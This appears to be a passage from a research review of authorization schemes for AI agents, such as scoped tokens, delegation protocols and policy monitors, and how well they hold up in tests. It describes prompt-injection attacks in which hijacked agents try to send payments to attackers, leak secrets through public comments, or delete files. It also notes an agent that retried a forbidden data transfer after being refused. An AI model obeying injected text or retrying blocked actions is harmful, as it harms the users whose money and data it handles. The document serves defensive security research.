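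Dantuluri and Sundi also measured how much an attacker gains by taking over one sub-agent. They generated 2,000 random delegations in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. The compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with the broad token, but with the broker it could perform exactly the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

The 1.5 comes from the size of the tasks the researchers generated. If each task had needed 50 actions, the sub-agent would have reached 50. Dantuluri and Sundi rightly put more weight on how the two systems grow. If the company adds another thousand tools, the holder of the broad token gains access to all of them, while the sub-agent with the narrow token gains access to none.

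The experiment provides limited evidence about one-way derivation, even though it uses HMAC tokens. Only the broker has the secret needed to make a token, so an agent cannot narrow its own and has to ask the broker each time. The agent was a script, written to isolate the authorization checks from the model's behavior. This is a reasonable way to test what a hijacked agent could do, but not whether a real agent would still finish its work. Dantuluri and Sundi leave a test with a live model to future work. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

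One attack on the broker did succeed, as expected. A thief who stole a token and could also present the victim's identity could use the token. Binding a token to an identity protects it only as well as the system protects that identity, just as proof of possession stops protecting a token once the private key leaks.

### Forged and altered tokens

Several studies tried to get a verifier to accept a token it should refuse. Dantuluri and Sundi attacked their own broker in 11 ways, such as deleting a restriction, loosening one, delegating another agent's token, and using the child of a cancelled token. All 11 attacks failed, and the broker accepted none of the 200,000 random or altered tokens they sent it afterward.

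The 200,000 failures are weak evidence that HMAC is secure. Each guess at a 256-bit signature has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right, so a sound function and a moderately flawed one would both produce this result. The test is better at finding mistakes in the broker's code, such as accepting a token it cannot parse.

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes the Agent Identity Protocol, which uses one signed token for a single delegation and a Biscuit token for a chain of them. Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each:

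| Attack | Rejected by AIP | Rejected by an ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using an email tool with permission only to search | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Delegating beyond the maximum depth | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Using a token that expired a minute ago | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Using a token signed with the wrong key | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Delegating without giving a reason | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
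| Changing a character in the token | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The verifier follows fixed rules, so repeating an attack 100 times adds little to trying it once, and the 600 trials are closer to six tests. The ordinary token missed two attacks because its format has no rule about depth or reasons, so the comparison reflects differences in features more than in strength.

The attacks also do not include overspending. An AIP token can state a budget of 50 cents, but the verifier does not add up what the agent spends. Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents. AIP also does not try to prevent an agent from misusing a permission within its scope.

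For *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) built a monitor that rejects unsigned or altered records before a model reads them and checks every attempt to delete a file. It rejected all 750 forged, tampered, replayed or unsigned records. Leong describes this as a test of whether the code works correctly, not an estimate of how well the monitor would resist an attacker who adapts.

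In the file deletion tests, agents tried 83 times to delete something outside their token's scope. In 34 of these attempts, the path looked correct but led through a symbolic link, which is a file system shortcut to another location. A verifier that compared only the text of the path would have allowed those 34. Leong's monitor followed the links and blocked every attempt. A separate set of 473 attacks on the monitor exposed one flaw in its code, which Leong fixed.

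### What the checks cost

All these checks are fast. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker takes about 2.6 microseconds to decide on a request and 5.4 to issue a narrower token, excluding network time. AIP's signatures take longer. Its single token is 356 bytes, and a verifier written in Rust checks it in 49 microseconds. In a chain, each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. After five delegations, the token is still under 2.5 kilobytes and takes less than a millisecond to verify.

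Prakash also timed AIP in ten runs with a live model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which an orchestrator delegated to a specialist. The protocol took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, less than 0.1%. HMAC's speed is a poor reason to choose it for agents like these, because they spend nearly all their time waiting for the model. HMAC has become more attractive since December because it doesn't depend on elliptic curves. AIP supports only Ed25519 signatures, and its first version has no way to switch to another method if the reports about elliptic curves turn out to be right.

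### Live models under attack

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, tested whether agents could still do useful work under strict authorization. In their system, the agent's model proposes a tool call, and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a short-lived token for it, signed with Ed25519. In their banking example, permission to send money covers one call and expires after 30 seconds.

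The policy engine also checks where important values came from, which a derived key cannot do by itself. Suppose a transaction record contains an injected instruction to send money to an attacker. Even if the agent is allowed to make payments, the engine blocks this one because the attacker's account number appears only in text that the policy treats as untrusted. It would allow a payment to an account that the user had named.

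They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection tests:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
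| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

This is the best evidence so far that limits outside the model stop most hijacked actions with only a modest loss in completed tasks. During attacks, the agents completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as before, and their completion rate on InjecAgent fell by 3 to 4 points. But Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once, turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, and did not test attackers who adapt to the defense.

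An adaptive attacker would gain little by writing more persuasive text, because persuasiveness does not affect the policy engine's decisions. The attacker would have to exploit a gap in the policy, as the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o did. Some used a tool-call argument that nobody had marked as important, and others brought in a value through a field that nobody had labeled untrusted. A third group only required the agent to say something, which a check on tool calls cannot prevent.

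The check on sources also handles ordinary invoices poorly. If the user asks an agent to pay invoice 31 and the account number appears only on the invoice, the engine will block the payment unless somebody has marked that field as trusted, and marking it as trusted also lets a forged invoice pass.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that hand confidential data to one another. Each agent has a grant that lists the purpose, kinds of data, operations and destinations it is allowed, and how many more times it may delegate. The system checks every action against a table of grants kept outside the agents, so it uses no derived keys.

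The tests of the DelegateGuard monitor used 45 attacks built from five office workflows. In each, the attacker tries to send data to an outside address, give a sub-agent extra authority, or keep acting after the user has cancelled the task. Two small open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. These models are much weaker than current leading ones, so the results show how the monitor performs when an agent nearly always obeys the attacker.

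In a longer test, agents exchanged messages and could revise their plans after a refusal. Without DelegateGuard, 38 of 45 attacked runs leaked data. With it, 9 did, and the agents still completed all 45 tasks in the runs without an attack. After one refusal, the model tried again to send the data to the same forbidden address.

Tran-Truong and colleagues also compared DelegateGuard's grants with a plain list of allowed destinations. In a set of 26 attacks, each method leaked three times. The plain list permitted all ten actions in which a worker continued after its task had been cancelled or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination, while DelegateGuard permitted none.

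### Harm within the permission

All nine leaks in the longer test came from the same workflow, in which an agent reviews code that contains an undisclosed security flaw and posts a comment that outsiders can read. The attacker had the agent put the secret in that comment.

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor cannot prevent such leaks if it checks only who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data and toward which destination, but not the content. If it permits a harmless comment, it must also permit one that contains the secret when the agent and the other stated details are the same, because it cannot distinguish the two requests. A derived key that authorizes posting comments has the same limit, since its label is the same for both.

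Checking the content of messages is an imperfect remedy. In a related test with scripted agents, a monitor that blocked every message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but the agents completed only 20% of their legitimate tasks, most of which involved sending confidential material to someone entitled to it.

Leong found a similar gap. Nothing outside a token's scope was deleted in any trial, but a deputy with a valid token caused deletions inside the scope in 31 of 42 trials. The near-target attacks in *On Task, Off Track* suggest this problem will be common. They succeeded several times as often as fixed attacks on every model tested. They also stay close to the user's task, so a token made for that task is more likely to permit them.

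Set against the five outcomes that people call escalation, the studies cover the following:

| Outcome | Tests and results |
|---|---|
| Recovering the parent key | No serious attempt; Dantuluri and Sundi tried a guessed secret, which failed |
| Obtaining a sibling or wider key | Dantuluri and Sundi, Prakash and Leong tried forged credentials or records, and all failed |
| Removing a restriction | Dantuluri and Sundi and Prakash blocked every attempt, as did Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao and Tran-Truong and colleagues when agents tried to delegate more than they had |
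| Getting a party with wider authority to act | Dantuluri and Sundi blocked it with a scripted agent; Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao and Tran-Truong and colleagues blocked most attempts with live models |
| Using a permission for an unintended purpose | Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao blocked many cases by checking sources; Tran-Truong and colleagues had nine leaks in 45 runs, and Leong had deletions in 31 of 42 |

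The last two rows matter more than the first, because the security proofs do not cover them, whereas no experiment was needed to show that HMAC is hard to invert.

### Who chooses the scope

A narrow token is useful only if somebody has worked out what the task requires, and in most of these experiments the researchers had done so. Dantuluri and Sundi's software generated each task together with its permissions, so the two always matched. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their AgentDojo policies after reading the descriptions of the users' tasks, although they fixed the policies before running the attacks. The owner of a real assistant has no list of tasks in advance and may ask for something nobody anticipated.

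Tran-Truong and colleagues tested what happens when the person who sets the permissions makes a mistake. They kept the monitor the same and changed only the original grant:

| Original grant | Attacks permitted, of 45 | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what the task needs | 0 | 0 |
| One outside address added for convenience | 30 | 0 |
| Permission to send data left out | 0 | 45 |
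| One unneeded operation added | 0 | 0 |

With one extra address in the grant, two of the three kinds of attack succeeded every time. The monitor was working correctly, but the grant permitted those actions, and every sub-agent inherited the mistake. Making a grant too narrow is also a serious mistake, but the task then fails and somebody fixes the grant the same day. When a grant is too broad, everything works, so the owner has no reason to look at it again until an attacker uses it.

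Key derivation has the same problem. A model asked to total this year's invoices might request the key for /invoices when it needs only /invoices/2026. In the archive with ten top-level folders, the broader key opens 131 folders instead of 13. Every key derived from it will be narrower, as intended, even though the /invoices key itself was ten times too broad for the task.

Progent has a model write the rules for each task, so nobody has to foresee every request. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared it with AgentCap, using GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the rules. The two systems stopped about the same share of attacks, but agents completed fewer tasks under Progent. Without attacks, they completed 68% under Progent and 78% under AgentCap. During attacks, they completed 60% and 75%. Progent's rules often allowed only predicted values, so agents could not use legitimate values they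 discovered later.

That is the safer kind of mistake, but users whose assistant fails a third of its tasks have a strong incentive to loosen the rules, and the easiest change is to allow everything. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might choose better.

People also make mistakes when they write permissions. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's policy-checking software found that two conflicting rules in one of their policies made it impossible to delete a customer's record. Such a tool can find contradictions and dangerous combinations, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out, but it can't determine whether the user's task needed either one.

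Vague requests make it harder to choose an agent's permissions and make the agent easier to hijack. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts tasks by how much the user leaves to the agent. On banking tasks given to Gemini 2.5 Flash without defenses, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent, 23.2% in the middle group, and 13.9% when the user specified everything. A request like "Pay the bill in this file" may need a broad permission because nobody knows what the file contains until the agent reads it. Agents are therefore likely to have the broadest permissions on the tasks where injected text is most likely to hijack them.

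Deriving the keys from the user's request before any agent reads strangers' text, as in the archive, also helps here. Tran-Truong and colleagues also recommend that any new outside destination require approval from a person or under an organization's rule, and that unlabeled data stay inside by default. Under those rules, an injected email could not add an address to the grant by itself, though it might still persuade the user to add one.

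### No test of agents that derive their own keys

In no known experiment do language-model agents themselves derive keys with a PRF. Dantuluri and Sundi use HMAC, but their broker computes it. AIP and AgentCap use signatures, and DelegateGuard looks up grants in a table. The closest system is CAPMAS, which Zhou and Zhang describe as combining macaroons with a method for choosing permissions by their meaning. They note that this choice may depend on a model, and that the cryptography only prevents later delegations from widening the chosen permissions.

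The missing experiment would have to test what an orchestrator does when it holds a parent key and decides which keys to derive; it would not have to test HMAC. Researchers could give the orchestrator the key for /invoices and a tool that derives keys, then assign tasks for which they know the smallest sufficient set of folders. They could count how often it derives a key for a folder higher than the task requires, how often it sends its own key along with the narrower one, and how often text in a poisoned invoice causes it to derive a key for the attacker.

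They could then repeat the tasks with ordinary software deriving the keys before any agent opens an invoice. If the orchestrator made few mistakes even against a determined attacker, designers could safely let agents delegate during a task. If it often derived keys for the attacker, designers would have a reason to keep parent keys away from agents, since an agent holding one can derive narrower credentials without asking anyone.
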